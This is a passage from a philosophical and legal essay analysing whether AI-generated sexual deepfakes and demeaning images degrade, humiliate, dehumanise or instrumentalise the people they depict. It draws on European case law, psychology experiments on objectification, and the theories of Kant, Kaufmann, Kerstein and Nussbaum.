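The Finnish court's reasoning can apply to a generated image, because it concerns the act of publishing a degrading picture. The Frankfurt court's reasoning cannot, because nobody did anything to a body. On the Dutch reasoning, a fake that its maker keeps hidden would not be severe enough to count as degrading, although it would not matter that the woman was unaware of it. So this case law expressly protects people who don't know how they were treated, but it gives little support to the claim that an image seen only by its maker degrades the woman it shows. It gives the claim more support if he shows the image to a group of friends,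 even if she never hears of it.

The elements resolve a question about the dead that the consent test left open. Suppose a stranger nudifies a photograph of a woman who has died and posts it. She can no longer refuse, but one justification for protecting the dead is that the act wrongs the person who once lived, who would have strongly objected. On that view the complaint is hers, not her widower's. This doesn't explain why the complaint seems weaker for a queen who died four centuries ago, since she would have objected just as strongly. The condition that people must generally recognise the act as an outrage partly explains this, because few people today feel outrage on the queen's behalf. But that seems to show only that people have stopped minding, not that the image no longer wrongs her.

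### When the person agreed

In 1991 Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, began appearing in discotheque shows where customers threw him, in protective gear, onto an air bed. That October the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge banned one of the shows, and Wackenheim himself challenged the ban in court and won. In 1995 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, reversed the decision. It ruled that throwing dwarfs is an affront to human dignity, that dignity is part of the public order that mayors protect, and that freedom to work did not prevent a ban. The company gave up the shows, and he lost his job.

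Manuel Wackenheim complained to the United Nations about France's ban on dwarf-throwing, arguing that there was no work for dwarfs in France and that dignity consists in having a job. In *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002), the Human Rights Committee considered only whether the ban discriminated against him, and found that it did not, because only people with dwarfism could be thrown. It accepted that the ban was necessary for public order, which involves human dignity, but did not discuss whether his consent to being thrown should have been decisive.

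In December 1981, Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled against licences for peep shows, where customers sat in separate cabins and put coins in a slot to watch a naked woman through a window. The judges objected to the coin mechanism and the one-way view, which they thought presented the woman as an object. They did not object to nakedness or striptease as such. They held that her consent made no difference because dignity is an objective value that nobody can validly give up.

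Some generated imagery closely resembles a peep show. A performer might, for example, license her likeness to a website where anonymous subscribers pay to order pictures of her one at a time. Under the reasoning of the 1981 peep-show ruling, the website would violate her dignity, while a nude she made and published herself probably would not.

Both rulings are open to the objection that they are paternalistic, because they override an adult's choice for that adult's own good. Wackenheim's lawyer accused the Council of State of reviving "moral order" and asked whether courts were now to rule on citizens' happiness. If moderators reasoned about images in the same way, people whose sexual tastes seem strange to the majority would probably be the first harmed.

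The objection is even stronger if dignity is a high rank. If officials forbid a duke to act in a farce for the sake of his dignity, he has not kept his rank, because part of having it is making such decisions himself. Wackenheim could say that he had let the customers throw him but had not agreed to the mayor's interference.

The French government replied that the ban on dwarf-throwing did not protect only him. It said it would be shocking to abandon respect for the individual because of one man's financial interests, to the detriment of the community to which he belonged. If customers get used to throwing people with dwarfism, others with the condition may be treated worse, and protecting them is not paternalism. But this argument needs evidence that the shows change how people treat others, and the claim that one woman's pictures affect women in general needs the same kind of evidence.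 Even with that evidence, a woman who agreed to the pictures would have no complaint of her own, just as the players in the Omega case had none.

One can also doubt that Wackenheim agreed freely, since he saw no other work available to him. This objection is sometimes a good one, and it applies to the man who lets his friends make a sexual fake of him because he is afraid of being left out. But it only casts doubt on a particular person's consent, not on the authority of consent in general. In Wackenheim's case, the ban also took away his job without providing another.

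A better reply separates judging from forbidding. People can think a picture degrading and still leave it online, just as they can think a job degrading without wanting the police to close the business. This answers the worry about censorship, but it answers less well the objection that telling a woman she has lowered herself is an insult.

An image of one identifiable adult can show degradation without degrading that person, and this distinction removes most of the difficulty in judging such images. A woman who commissions a picture of herself in chains is shown as degraded, but nobody has degraded her, because she chose the scene and can have the picture deleted. Kirkpatrick's view that a maker does not wrong someone who agreed therefore holds for degrading images too, as long as she keeps that control. The performer on the website may not keep it, because strangers order scenes she has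 not seen. If Benn is right that nobody can give unlimited consent to sexual images, she has not agreed to those scenes. The German judges' complaint about the one-way view has some force there, but her lack of consent to those images already explains why. So neither the French ruling nor the German one gives a good reason to condemn generated sexual images whose subjects really agreed to them.

### Degrading and humiliating

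The European Court partly defines degradation by humiliation, and lawyers who write about war crimes treat the two words as almost interchangeable. Most images that humiliate or degrade a person do both. An image can do only one, though, because humiliation concerns a person's self-respect, while degradation concerns the rank that others assign her.

A friend might run a Muslim woman's photograph through an enhancement tool, not notice that it has removed her headscarf, and post the result in a group for their mosque. She would have a sound reason to think her self-respect injured, because people whose respect she needs would have seen her bareheaded, but the friend would not have treated her as lower than anyone else. If opponents of her journalism instead removed the scarf and posted the picture beneath her articles, they would humiliate her too, but they would also degrade her by treating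 her, much as the prison treated Yankov, as someone whose appearance others may alter because of what she wrote.

The difference between humiliation and degradation is easier to see in generated text, where no one's appearance changes. Suppose a man has a chatbot write a story in which a named colleague forgets his speech in front of the company and runs offstage in tears. He then sends the story round the office. The colleague may well be humiliated, but forgetting a speech does not lower his rank as a human being. If the story instead makes a black colleague a contented slave on the man's estate, it does lower his rank, even if every reader finds it charming and nobody laughs at him.

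Humiliation and degradation also differ when the victim is dead. A nudified picture of a living woman in her colleagues' group chat both humiliates and degrades her. If strangers share the same picture after her death, it can still degrade her in the sense that the Rome Statute elements allow, but it is hard to see how it could humiliate her, since she no longer has any self-respect to injure.

The singer is a closer case. The fan changed how the public sees her body without asking her and without any justification, and admiration is no better an excuse than the Bulgarian claim about parasites. He wasn't punishing her or putting her in her place, but the European Court does not require that, so degradation fits her case better than humiliation does. It is less certain that the image is severe enough. The main reason for calling it degrading is that someone else decided what the public would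 see of her, which is nearly the same reason the consent test already gives.

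## Dehumanisation

Degradation lowers people's rank among human beings, whereas dehumanisation, as Sophie Oliver defines it in the volume by Kaufmann and colleagues, denies wholly or partly that they are human. Her chapter is mainly about genocide, torture and the Nazi camps, but she also finds milder forms in everyday prejudice, and thinks the threshold depends partly on time and place. She asks, for example, whether denying people the vote because of their race or sex is dehumanising, and leaves the question open.

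Oliver draws on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who wrote about massacres in 1973, to explain what dehumanised people lose. Kelman held that we see people as fully human when we grant them identity and community. Identity means being an individual, distinguishable from others and able to make choices, while community means belonging to a network of people who care for each other and respect each other's rights. People who lose community fall outside others' moral concern, so others can harm them, or watch them being harmed, without much guilt.

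The psychologist Nick Haslam distinguishes two forms of dehumanisation. In the animal-like form, people deny someone the qualities that separate humans from animals, such as reason, civility, refinement and moral sense, as when the killers in the Rwandan genocide called Tutsi "cockroaches". In the machine-like form, they deny someone the qualities that separate humans from objects, such as feeling, warmth, individuality and agency. Primo Levi described prisoners at Auschwitz marching like automatons.

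These lists describe how people think of others, and using them as a test of who is human would be a mistake. Oliver quotes the camp survivor Robert Antelme, who objected that defining humanity by such qualities repeats the logic of the camps, because it excludes anyone who has lost those qualities.

Oliver also says that whoever humiliates, degrades or instrumentalises a person denies their humanity to some extent. If so, almost every image in the other three categories is also dehumanising, and the category doesn't help to sort them. It is more useful if limited to pictures and texts that liken the person depicted to an animal or a thing, or present them as someone who doesn't count.

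### Animals, faces and slurs

A generated picture of a black footballer with an ape's body, posted after a match, portrays him as lacking reason and refinement, and repeats an old racist comparison that puts him outside the human community. A picture of a minister as a fox portrays him as cunning, which is a human vice, and the joke depends on viewers thinking of him as a politician. Neither man agreed to his picture, so the consent test cannot distinguish the two, but Haslam's account can. His account also covers pictures with no animal in them. Oliver gives the naked prisoners on leashes at Abu Ghraib as an example of treating human bodies as animals, and a generated image of a colleague on a leash makes the same comparison.

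Face swaps fit Kelman's idea of identity imperfectly. The maker can replace the original performer's face with anyone's, which makes her interchangeable, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists interchangeability as one way of treating a person as a thing. The woman whose face he adds is not interchangeable to him, since he usually chose her in particular. But she does lose the other part of identity, the ability to make choices, in what Rini and Cohen call virtual domination. A video with a cloned voice also makes her appear to say things she never said. Oliver cites Elaine Scarry's account of torture, in which a prisoner who confesses hears their own voice saying someone else's words. The comparison is limited because the prisoner really does speak, under great pain, and the woman does not.

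There is some evidence that people care less about the performer. *Judgements of Deepfake Sexual Abuse Victims* reports an experiment in which 321 people read about a victim whose face or body someone had used in a sexual deepfake. They thought the two acts equally criminal but blamed the victim more, and expected her to suffer less, when her body had been used. Calling her a sex worker strengthened the effect. Participants may have expected less harm because few people would recognise a body without its face, but that doesn't explain why they blamed her more. AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* describes a sex worker in Britain, called Laura in the report, who was used to posting lewd photographs of herself. She still felt sick when she found a fake of herself kissing a celebrity, which was much tamer than her own pictures but which she had not chosen.

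Slurs against a religious or ethnic group can take away both of Kelman's qualities. If a man has a chatbot write a page describing his Muslim neighbour and her family as vermin, the page presents her as indistinguishable from the rest of a swarm, and the swarm as something to get rid of. Other Muslims who read the page also have a complaint, because he could substitute any of their names for hers. A slur without such a comparison is harder to classify. It may express contempt for people the speaker considers human but inferior, in which case degradation describes it better, though readers may disagree about where to draw this line.

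### The picture, its maker and its viewers

Calling an image dehumanising may mean that it shows a person as less than human, that its maker sees the person that way, or that its viewers come to see them that way. Any of these can be true without the others. A teenager might make a picture of a footballer as an ape to get attention, while knowing that the footballer is as human as he is. People who see it may think less of the teenager rather than the footballer.

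Philosophers disagree about what the word should cover. David Livingstone Smith, in a conversation published by Phi Beta Kappa (2024), defines dehumanisation as the attitude of seeing others as less than human creatures. He wants to distinguish it from the many other ways people harm and denigrate each other. Killmister (2023), in *A Metaphysics of Dehumanization*, starts from what people do to others instead of what they think of them, and offers this as a supplement to existing accounts. By posting a picture he doesn't believe in, the teenager might dehumanise the footballer on a definition like Killmister's, but not on Smith's.

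A maker's attitude can't be inspected directly, so the best evidence of it is what makers say about themselves. PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* describes a survey in which people who had created sexual deepfakes most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or show off. About 22% of creators and 26% of sharers said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation. The target was most often a current or former sexual partner. None of these motives requires a maker to believe the target is subhuman. A man trying out an app may not be thinking about the woman in the image at all, which is closer to treating her as a thing than to believing she is one.

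Oliver emphasises the role of viewers. She describes a triangle of victim, perpetrator and bystander, and argues that if all three see the victim as less than human, nobody is left to give a different account of her. So it matters whether sexual pictures change how viewers see the people in them.

### Experiments with sexualised photographs

In *More Than a Body* (2011), Gray, Knobe and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles nudification quite closely. They used portraits of ten pornographic performers from a book that shows each one clothed and naked, with the same pose, expression and lighting, and they blurred the sexual parts. They showed 565 people recruited online one picture each and asked how capable the person in it was compared with the average person. Six questions concerned agency, such as planning and self-control, and six concerned experience, such as feeling pain or joy.

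On a five-point scale, the naked performers scored 2.92 for agency and the clothed ones 3.26, a difference of a little over half a standard deviation. For experience, the naked performers scored slightly higher, 3.28 against 3.18. Gray and colleagues call this a "redistribution of mind". Viewers thought naked people were less able to think and control themselves but, if anything, more able to feel, and so saw them more as animals than as things. The naked performers also scored lower for mind overall, so the redistribution was not quite even. Haslam lists agency among the qualities that separate people from objects, but Gray and colleagues use the word for planning and self-control, which are closer to his idea of reason.

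The effect grew when the picture was sexual. In a smaller experiment, 66 people rated the same woman shown clothed, naked, or in a sexual pose from a film cover. Her agency score fell from 2.92 when she was clothed to 2.58 in the sexual pose, while her experience score rose from 2.91 to 3.45.

Another experiment tested whether people actually show less concern for someone they see as a body. Participants chose how many electric shocks, up to 40, to give a man in another room, who didn't really receive any. They chose an average of 13.7 for a man photographed in a shirt and 8.0 for a man photographed without one. On Kelman's account, one would expect the opposite. But the analysis included only 35 people's choices, the men in the photographs weren't posing sexually, and the researchers had asked participants to keep their partner safe. The result is therefore weak evidence about how classmates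 would treat a woman after seeing a fake nude of her.

FORRT's *More than a body*, an entry in a catalogue of replication attempts, lists one replication of this work, from 2021, which reproduced all the findings. Other results are weaker. *Class and objectification* reports that viewers attributed slightly less mind to sexualised people than to others (4.75 against 4.84), but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' own ranking of their social class rather than an objective measure of it. *The Impact of Sexualized Video Game Content and Cognitive Load* reports that sexualised content had no effect on how much humanity participants attributed to a rape victim. It suggests that this was because participants had learned a good deal about the victim before rating her, and people identify more with those they know more about. If so, experiments with photographs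 of strangers may exaggerate how much a fake nude changes what a woman's colleagues think of her.

The measures are a further problem. *My Physical Appearance at the Center of Others’ Concerns* notes that Haslam's two forms rarely appear as separate groups when researchers check statistically which answers go together. In *Dehumanization of male and female targets in the context of sexual objectification*, Zimmermann (2025) had participants in Vienna meet two models in person, one of them in revealing clothes, and rate both on 39 traits. He recruited about half the 140 people he wanted. The traits meant to measure what separates humans from animals had a reliability of 0.09 for the model in revealing clothes and 0.13 for the other, where 1 means perfect consistency. Ratings this inconsistent can't show which form of dehumanisation took place, or whether any did.

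### Whether viewers see women as objects

Some psychologists make the stronger claim that viewers literally process sexualised women as objects. In 2012 Philippe Bernard and colleagues briefly showed 78 people sexualised photographs of men and women, some upside down, and tested whether they could recognise each one. People usually have more trouble recognising a human body upside down, and the researchers assumed that this is less true of objects. Participants recognised the men less well upside down, but the women equally well either way up.

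The photographs may explain this result, because Bernard and colleagues used different ones for the two orientations. When Schmidt and Kistemaker showed every picture both ways up in 2015, it was the women whom people recognised less well upside down. Zogmaister, Durante and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring objectification through the Body Inversion Paradigm*, got the original result when they showed the original pictures to 101 people. With new pictures and two further groups of 100, they found no difference between men and women. They also cite a study in which turning pictures upside down affected recognition of naked shop mannequins as much as recognition of clothed women, which by the logic of the test would mean that viewers see the mannequins as just as human as the women.

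Bernard, Gervais and colleagues (2015), in *Commentary The sexualized-body-inversion hypothesis revisited*, defended their conclusion by noting that another researcher had replicated the experiment exactly. This is weak support, because an exact replication would inherit any fault in the photographs. *Assessing neural responses towards objectified human targets and objects* supports the claim better. It reports that people's brain responses differed less between objectified women and doll-like objects than between other people and such objects. But even if that finding holds up, a brief similarity in perception would not show that people believe a woman has no feelings.

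### Experiments with generated images

No published experiment appears to have shown people a generated sexual image and then measured how human they thought the person in it was. The closest, *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations* (Eaton, Scott and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 1,925 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. A designer used AI and photo editing to make six nude figures, a woman and a man for each of three races (black, East Asian and white). The women's bodies differed only in skin tone, as did the men's. Each participant saw one figure and imagined that somebody had taken a clothed photograph of the person from social media, undressed them with an app and shared the result.

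Eaton and colleagues asked participants about blame and harm. Participants rated the harm of making the image at 4.17 out of 5 when it showed a woman and 4.04 when it showed a man. American participants rated this harm lower for the black woman (3.78) than for the East Asian woman (4.05) or the white woman (4.11). They made no such distinction about sharing the image, and British and Australian participants made none for either act. The researchers had predicted less concern for black victims, partly because of the long history of dehumanising black people. The American result fits that prediction, but it also fits the stereotype of black women as promiscuous, which exaggerates their sexual desire rather than denying their humanity. Because nobody saw a clothed version of the figures, the experiment can't show whether nudity changed how participants saw them.

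Real photographs may therefore be a poor guide to generated ones. The performers in the book chose to pose naked, and viewers might reasonably draw conclusions about them from that choice. A woman in a fake made no such choice, so viewers who know the image is fake have no reason to think she lacks self-control, though they may think so anyway. *Subjective Responses of Gynephilic Men and Women*, which compares real and artificial nudes, cites research in which a deepfake gave people a worse impression of a politician even though they knew it was fake.

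### The objection that only a person can be shamed

In *Humanism: A Critique* (2016), the philosopher Kate Manne argues that people attribute too much cruelty to dehumanisation. The view she criticises, which she calls humanism, holds that brutal and degrading behaviour often comes from seeing its targets as subhuman, and that people who recognised their common humanity would find it hard to mistreat each other. One of her examples is Elliot Rodger, who murdered six people in California in 2014 and was enraged that attractive women had not wanted him. His anger makes sense only if he thought these women could have given him affection and had decided against it, because people don't resent objects for turning them down.

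Propagandists compare their victims to rats, lice and snakes, but the psychologist Harriet Over argues in *Seven Challenges for the Dehumanization Hypothesis* (2021) that even in the most extreme cases they do not treat their victims as people treat such animals. They deny the victims some human qualities and attribute others to them. Over also doubts that people harm others because they see them as less than human.

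This objection is strong for sexual deepfakes. In the Australian interviews by Flynn and colleagues, makers who shared images most commonly sent them to the woman herself, to her friends and family, or to their own friends. One man was tempted to post fakes of his former partner on pornography sites to damage her career. Plans like these depend on the woman being a person with a career, parents whose opinion she values, and a capacity for shame. The people who circulated a fabricated video of Rana Ayyub were retaliating for her activism, and retaliation only makes sense against someone responsible for her actions.

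Many sexual deepfakes may humiliate because they do not dehumanise. They usually depict the woman as wanting and choosing sex, and the maker hopes that people will despise her for that choice. Viewers can't blame her for it unless they regard her as someone who makes choices. Smith, who defends the idea of dehumanisation in cases of genocide and racism, has repeatedly argued that it does not apply to misogyny, because men who are hostile to women may think them lesser people but still human.

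### What defenders reply

Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, argue that Over attacks a straw man. On their account, to dehumanise someone is to see them as lacking humanness to some degree, so perpetrators can dehumanise their victims while still crediting them with some human qualities. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, agree that she attacks an exaggerated version of the theory, but think her positive suggestions raise questions that researchers need to answer. They treat humanity as a category built around a typical example, so people can seem closer to or further from that example.

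A review in the magazine Areo (2019) makes the same reply to Manne about Rodger, arguing that he did not think of women as mere things but failed to credit them with autonomy and responsiveness to reason. One could say this of the man who threatened to make naked pictures of Zara after she turned him down. He knew she had made a decision, but he didn't treat it as one he had to accept. This seems true, but the consent test already condemns disregarding a person's refusal.

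The reply also makes the category very broad. If any reduction in perceived humanity counts as dehumanisation, the naked portraits in the 2011 experiment dehumanised the performers, and so perhaps do many holiday photographs the people in them. According to PsyPost's *Exposing baby bumps lowers perceptions of women’s humanness, study finds*, participants in three studies rated women with bare pregnant bellies as less warm, competent and moral than women who covered them. Some of this difference may be ordinary disapproval. A category that includes both a bare belly and a picture of a man as an ape gives a moderator little help in judging how serious an image is.

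Oliver's chapter suggests a different reply, that the cruelty comes first and makes the victims look less than human to the people who inflict it. When an interviewer asked Franz Stangl, who had commanded the Treblinka extermination camp, why the guards humiliated people they were going to kill anyway, he answered that it conditioned the men who had to carry out the killing. Manne could be right that the first man to post fakes in a group chat knows exactly whom he is shaming, and the chat's members could still come to see women differently after a year of such pictures. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

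Ng (2021), in *Humanism: A Defense*, answers Manne by defending humanism as a way of criticising society, and also argues against Smith's approach to dehumanisation. She emphasises the relation between the psychological and the political, which suggests that arguing about what is in a perpetrator's head can't settle the whole dispute. The maker's beliefs don't settle how to judge an image either. The picture of the footballer shows him as an ape whatever its maker believes, and it probably hurts more if the maker recognises him as human, since the maker then chose the comparison as an insult.

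An image can also both humiliate and dehumanise. If a man sends a woman's parents a generated picture of her naked on a leash, humiliation explains why he sent it to them, and dehumanisation explains why he chose the leash instead of an ordinary nude. Humiliation is the better primary category here because he is relying on her parents to see their daughter in the picture. If he posts the same picture on a forum where nobody knows her, among hundreds of pictures of other women on leashes, the case for dehumanisation is much stronger.

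## Instrumentalisation

Instrumentalisation differs from machine-like dehumanisation in that it concerns how someone uses a person rather than how they see that person. A man who posts a woman's picture on a forum among hundreds like it may simply have needed a face to use and have no opinion about whether she is fully human.

### Kant's rule and the object formula

Immanuel Kant gave the rule against merely using people its classic form in 1785, as one version of what he took to be the supreme principle of morality. It requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". The word "merely" matters because people can use each other without doing anything wrong. Samuel Kerstein gives the example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, of waiters who use customers to earn tips and customers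 who use waiters to get a meal. Being of use can even be important to people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Objectification*, Leslie Green thinks that the greatest fear of people who are old, severely disabled or long out of work is that nobody has any use for them.

Kant's example of mere use is a borrower who promises to repay a loan with no intention of doing so. Kant writes that the lender "cannot possibly agree" to this treatment. Philosophers have drawn several tests of mere use from that passage, including whether the person used could share the other's aim, had any chance to refuse, or actually consented. A man who secretly nudifies a colleague's portrait and sells the result usually fails all of these tests, so the choice between them matters mainly in less ordinary cases.

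In the 1950s the German jurist Günter Dürig turned Kant's rule into a test for constitutional law, known as the object formula, which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court then adopted (Bratiloveanu 2014, *Objektformel*). Under this test, someone violates dignity by reducing a concrete human being to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. Such a violation is serious in German law because the first article of the constitution declares dignity inviolable, and the constitution protects that pledge even against amendment, as the legal scholar Thilo Rensmann notes.

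"Replaceable quantity" aptly describes how the forum treats the women. But the formula leaves much to the judgment of whoever applies it. In the case translated as *Life imprisonment*, a lower court argued that a mandatory life sentence reduces a criminal to a mere object, because he can never return to society. The Constitutional Court upheld the sentence in 1977, provided that prisoners keep a realistic chance of release. Appealing to Kant doesn't settle such disagreements either. According to von der Pfordten's *On the Dignity of Man in Kant* (2009), the *Groundwork* doesn't attach dignity to the rule against treating people merely as means.

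The object formula is also unclear about consent. The judges in the German peep-show case gave the woman's agreement no weight. Applying the formula to images requires a more exact account of what counts as using a person and how consent affects that.

### Kaufmann's definition

In *Instrumentalization*, his chapter in the 2011 volume on violations of dignity, the philosopher Paulus Kaufmann works out what must be true for someone to use a tool such as a hammer or a knife. He then applies three conditions to people.

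The first condition is interaction, meaning that one person uses another only by doing something that has a foreseeable effect on them. Similarly, someone who only looks at a hammer or talks about it is not using it.

The second condition, according to Kaufmann, is that the user's goal must not "essentially refer" to the person used. A goal essentially refers to someone if nobody could state it without naming or describing that person. Similarly, someone who sharpens a knife is not yet using it, because the sharpness they want is a state of the knife itself. In one of Kaufmann's examples, Ron sees that Jill likes a scarf, pretends he has forgotten something, and goes back to buy her the scarf for Christmas. In another, a driver stuck behind a cyclist overtakes and shouts abuse at him. Ron is not using Jill, because his goal is to please her, and the driver is not using the cyclist, because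 the driver's goal is to offend him.

The third condition is that the user believes the other person's presence or participation will help. The chemical company Chisso released mercury into the sea near Minamata in Japan and severely harmed about 10,000 people. Its business would have been easier if nobody had lived there, so it harmed them without using them. Kaufmann also imagines an assassin whose badly aimed shot hits the president only because the president's driver happens to slow down. The driver helped, but the assassin had not planned on it and so did not use him.

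Using people in this sense is often innocent. A person who climbs on a friend's back to pick an apple uses the friend, and a passenger uses a taxi driver. Use becomes mere use when the user has no justified belief that the other person consents to the interaction and its terms. Kaufmann considers a belief justified when the person has good evidence for it. People can consent with a nod or even by staying silent, and friends who have often done the same thing together may not need to ask.

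Kaufmann deliberately departs from Kant. Kant's ban on mere use covers all the duties he called perfect, whereas Kaufmann wants to capture what people ordinarily mean by "using" someone. On Kaufmann's account, people who insult, neglect or humiliate others also violate their dignity, but don't thereby use them.

### Four makers

Suppose a man nudifies women's profile pictures and sells the results to subscribers. He can foresee that this will affect each woman, since people she knows may see the picture. He wants money, a goal he can state without mentioning her, and he believes her face will help him get it. She has not agreed, so he merely uses her. A blackmailer who makes a fake and demands payment to keep it private also merely uses his victim. He threatens humiliation only as a way to get money, since he would take it from anyone.

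A second man wants arousal and nudifies whichever portrait comes up first. If he posts the picture where people might recognise the woman, he merely uses her. Another woman could take her place in his plan without his noticing, which is close to Dürig's replaceable quantity. If he keeps the picture to himself, nothing he does has a foreseeable effect on her, so the definition's first condition fails and, by that definition, he hasn't used her at all.

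A third man wants sexual pictures of one particular singer and wouldn't accept pictures of anyone else. He can't state that goal without naming her. On Kaufmann's definition, his goal essentially refers to her, so he does not use her, even if he publishes the pictures.

The fourth man makes fakes of a former partner and sends them to her parents to hurt her. His goal is about her, like the angry driver's, so he does not use her either. He does use her parents, because he needs them to see the pictures, his goal is not about them, and he has no reason to think they agree to play this part.

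### Whether these results are defects

It seems right that the former partner's act does not count as use. He and the seller both act without the woman's consent, but they wrong her differently. If the pictures did not trouble her, he would have failed, while the seller would probably never find out. The former partner humiliates her, and a definition that also called this use would blur that difference. The result does not excuse him, because Kaufmann never says that mere use is the only way to violate someone's dignity.

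The result for the singer's fan is much harder to accept. Kaufmann derives the phrase "essentially refer" from goals that are meant to be good or bad for the other person, as Ron's and the driver's are. The fan is not trying to please or hurt the singer, and his goal refers to her only because he finds her attractive. One could also describe his goal as arousal, which her face happens to produce, and then he does use her. He may not know which description is true, and it seems wrong that a woman's complaint should depend on it. The narrower idea, that people don't use someone when they aim at what is good or bad for her, gives a better result, because it counts the fan as using the singer and still treats the former partner separately.

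The private picture is harder to judge, because the interaction condition, which excludes it, gives a plausible result in other cases. Kerstein describes some young men lost in the Rocky Mountains who secretly follow another hiker down, relying on his knowledge of the way. They use his knowledge without asking him, yet it seems far-fetched to say they wrong him. The interaction condition explains why, since following him at a distance has no effect on him. But a man with a hidden file has no effect on the woman in it either. Anyone who thinks the young men innocent and the man with the file guilty has to explain the difference. The obvious explanation is that his picture is sexual, but that is not an objection about use.

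Kerstein's own definition is broader. He proposed in 2013 that one person uses another by intentionally doing something to or with them for some end, while intending their presence or participation to contribute to that end. The end may concern the person being used. The former partner therefore uses the woman he wants to hurt, since without her there would be nobody to hurt. The fan also uses the singer, if publishing a picture of her counts as doing something to her.

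This account also implies that a doctor who treats a patient to save the patient's life uses the patient. Derek Parfit found this kind of result implausible, though Kerstein replies that doctors clearly do use patients when they test a new drug on them, even if they also hope to help them. The account's breadth is a bigger problem for sorting images. If hurting someone is a way of using them, then almost every maker who publishes a fake uses the person depicted. Without her consent, most of them would probably merely use her, and a moderator would learn little more from the label "instrumentalised" than that she did not agree.

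Kerstein's account might cover the private picture, but only if using something that came from a person counts as using the person. His encyclopedia entry leaves that question open for cell samples and social media data. According to a review of his 2013 book *How to Treat Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he discusses the moral dangers of using donated specimens for purposes the donors never intended. A portrait that a woman uploaded for her employer's website is a fairly close parallel, since she also provided it for one purpose and a stranger used it for another. But unlike a photograph, a cell sample was once part of the donor's body.

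Martha Nussbaum (1995), in *Objectification*, lists use, which she calls instrumentality, as one of seven ways of treating a person as a thing. The others are:

- denying that she can make her own decisions
- treating her as passive
- treating her as interchangeable
- treating her as something others may break into
- treating her as something to own or sell
- ignoring her feelings

None of Nussbaum's seven ways of treating a person as an object implies any other. She illustrates this with a ballpoint pen and a Monet painting. Both are objects with owners, but only the pen can be replaced by another of its kind.

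Her list describes all four makers. The seller treats women as tools and merchandise. The man who takes the first portrait he finds treats a woman like the pen, and the fan treats the singer more like the Monet. The former partner overrides the woman's decision to leave and treats her privacy as something he may break into, but he takes her feelings into account because his plan depends on them. The philosopher Rae Langton has added three more features, including reducing a person to their appearance. That feature applies to nearly every generated likeness, since the software needs only a record of how somebody looks.

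But a list that describes every maker doesn't settle any case by itself. Nussbaum calls objectification a loose cluster of ideas and declines to say which features are enough for it. She also argues that, depending on the context, some forms are harmless or even a wonderful part of sexual life. Papadaki (2012), in *Understanding Objectification*, asks whether treating people instrumentally is especially wrong among the seven features. The four makers give some reason to doubt that it is, because the former partner probably does the most harm and, on Kaufmann's definition, doesn't use the woman at all.

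### What makers say they wanted

People who make these images often have several motives. In their Australian interviews, Flynn and colleagues asked makers and targeted people why the images were made. The makers were eight men and two women, aged 22 to 53. The interviewees gave four kinds of reason: money, curiosity, causing harm and the approval of friends. Only targeted people mentioned money. Four of them had met someone online who then threatened to share sexual fakes of them unless they paid. When one man refused, the blackmailer sent a picture to his friend. Only makers mentioned curiosity, most often those over 35. Both makers and targeted people mentioned harm and approval. People described harm as the aim only when the target was a partner or former partner, or had turned the maker down.

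A maker can state goals such as curiosity or impressing friends without mentioning the woman in the picture. On Kaufmann's definition, the makers who said they had nothing against her are therefore the clearest cases of instrumentalisation. One man described a group of up to 20 people who edited and shared pictures from the OnlyFans account of a member's former girlfriend. He said they hadn't seen her side of it and "didn't really care", and that the group considered the pictures fair game because she had put them online herself. Her doing so might show that she agreed to subscribers seeing the pictures, but it did not justify the group in believing that she agreed to the edits.

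Motives can also be mixed. One of the two men who wanted revenge on a former partner called his fakes "art" and spoke of the reactions and long conversations they brought him. He was humiliating her, and insofar as he wanted the attention, he was also using her.

None of the four motives is sexual arousal, possibly because all ten makers had shared their images. People who keep them for private use may be less likely to volunteer for an interview. Le and Döring found such people on Reddit. They analysed 134 posts about particular cases, published between 2017 and early 2025, 30 of them written by makers, and studied seven discussions closely. One maker said he no longer watched ordinary pornography and was "addicted" to sexual images of his friends. The person depicted was a current or former friend or acquaintance of the maker in half the posts and a stranger in 27.6%.

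The figures don't measure how common each kind of maker is, because nobody checked the stories and a woman is unlikely to find out, and post about it, when a stranger makes an image of her in private. They do show that the problem raised by the singer's fan extends well beyond celebrities. The man who makes images of his friends wants them because the people shown are his friends, and it is hard to state his goal without describing those people. On a literal reading of Kaufmann's definition, he uses none of them, even if he publishes the images. That is a strong reason to prefer the narrower version, on which only goals that are meant to be good or bad for the person fall outside use.

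The other maker Le and Döring studied had put the face of a woman he liked onto performers' bodies while upset by a romantic rejection. He wrote that he had neither shared nor kept the images. He was so ashamed that he had thought of suicide, and he worried that apologising might hurt her further. Since nothing he did reached her, his conduct fails the interaction condition, and he did not use her. He clearly felt that he had done something to her, but his guilt doesn't prove that he had.

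### Why the category cannot overrule consent

Kaufmann defines mere use partly in terms of consent. If the person depicted freely agreed and the maker had good reason to think so, he didn't merely use her, whatever the picture shows. If she did not agree, instrumentalisation may still not apply, as with the former partner, but that doesn't make the picture acceptable.

The two tests can still give different results, depending on what the maker believed. Suppose an impostor forges a performer's signature and sells an agency the right to generate sexual images of her. If the forgery is good enough, the agency is justified in believing that she agreed, so it does not merely use her, although its images fail the consent test. Someone can also be merely used despite consenting. In a case Kerstein discusses, a salesman threatens to reveal that his office manager is a lesbian unless she gives him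 some sales leads. Everyone in the office already knows, company policy entitles him to the leads, and she takes the threat for a bad joke and hands them over. She agrees freely, but he has no reason to think so. Someone could get permission for a sexual picture in the same way. Such cases affect how much to blame the maker, but not whether the person depicted can object to the picture. The performer can demand the removal of her images however careful the agency was.

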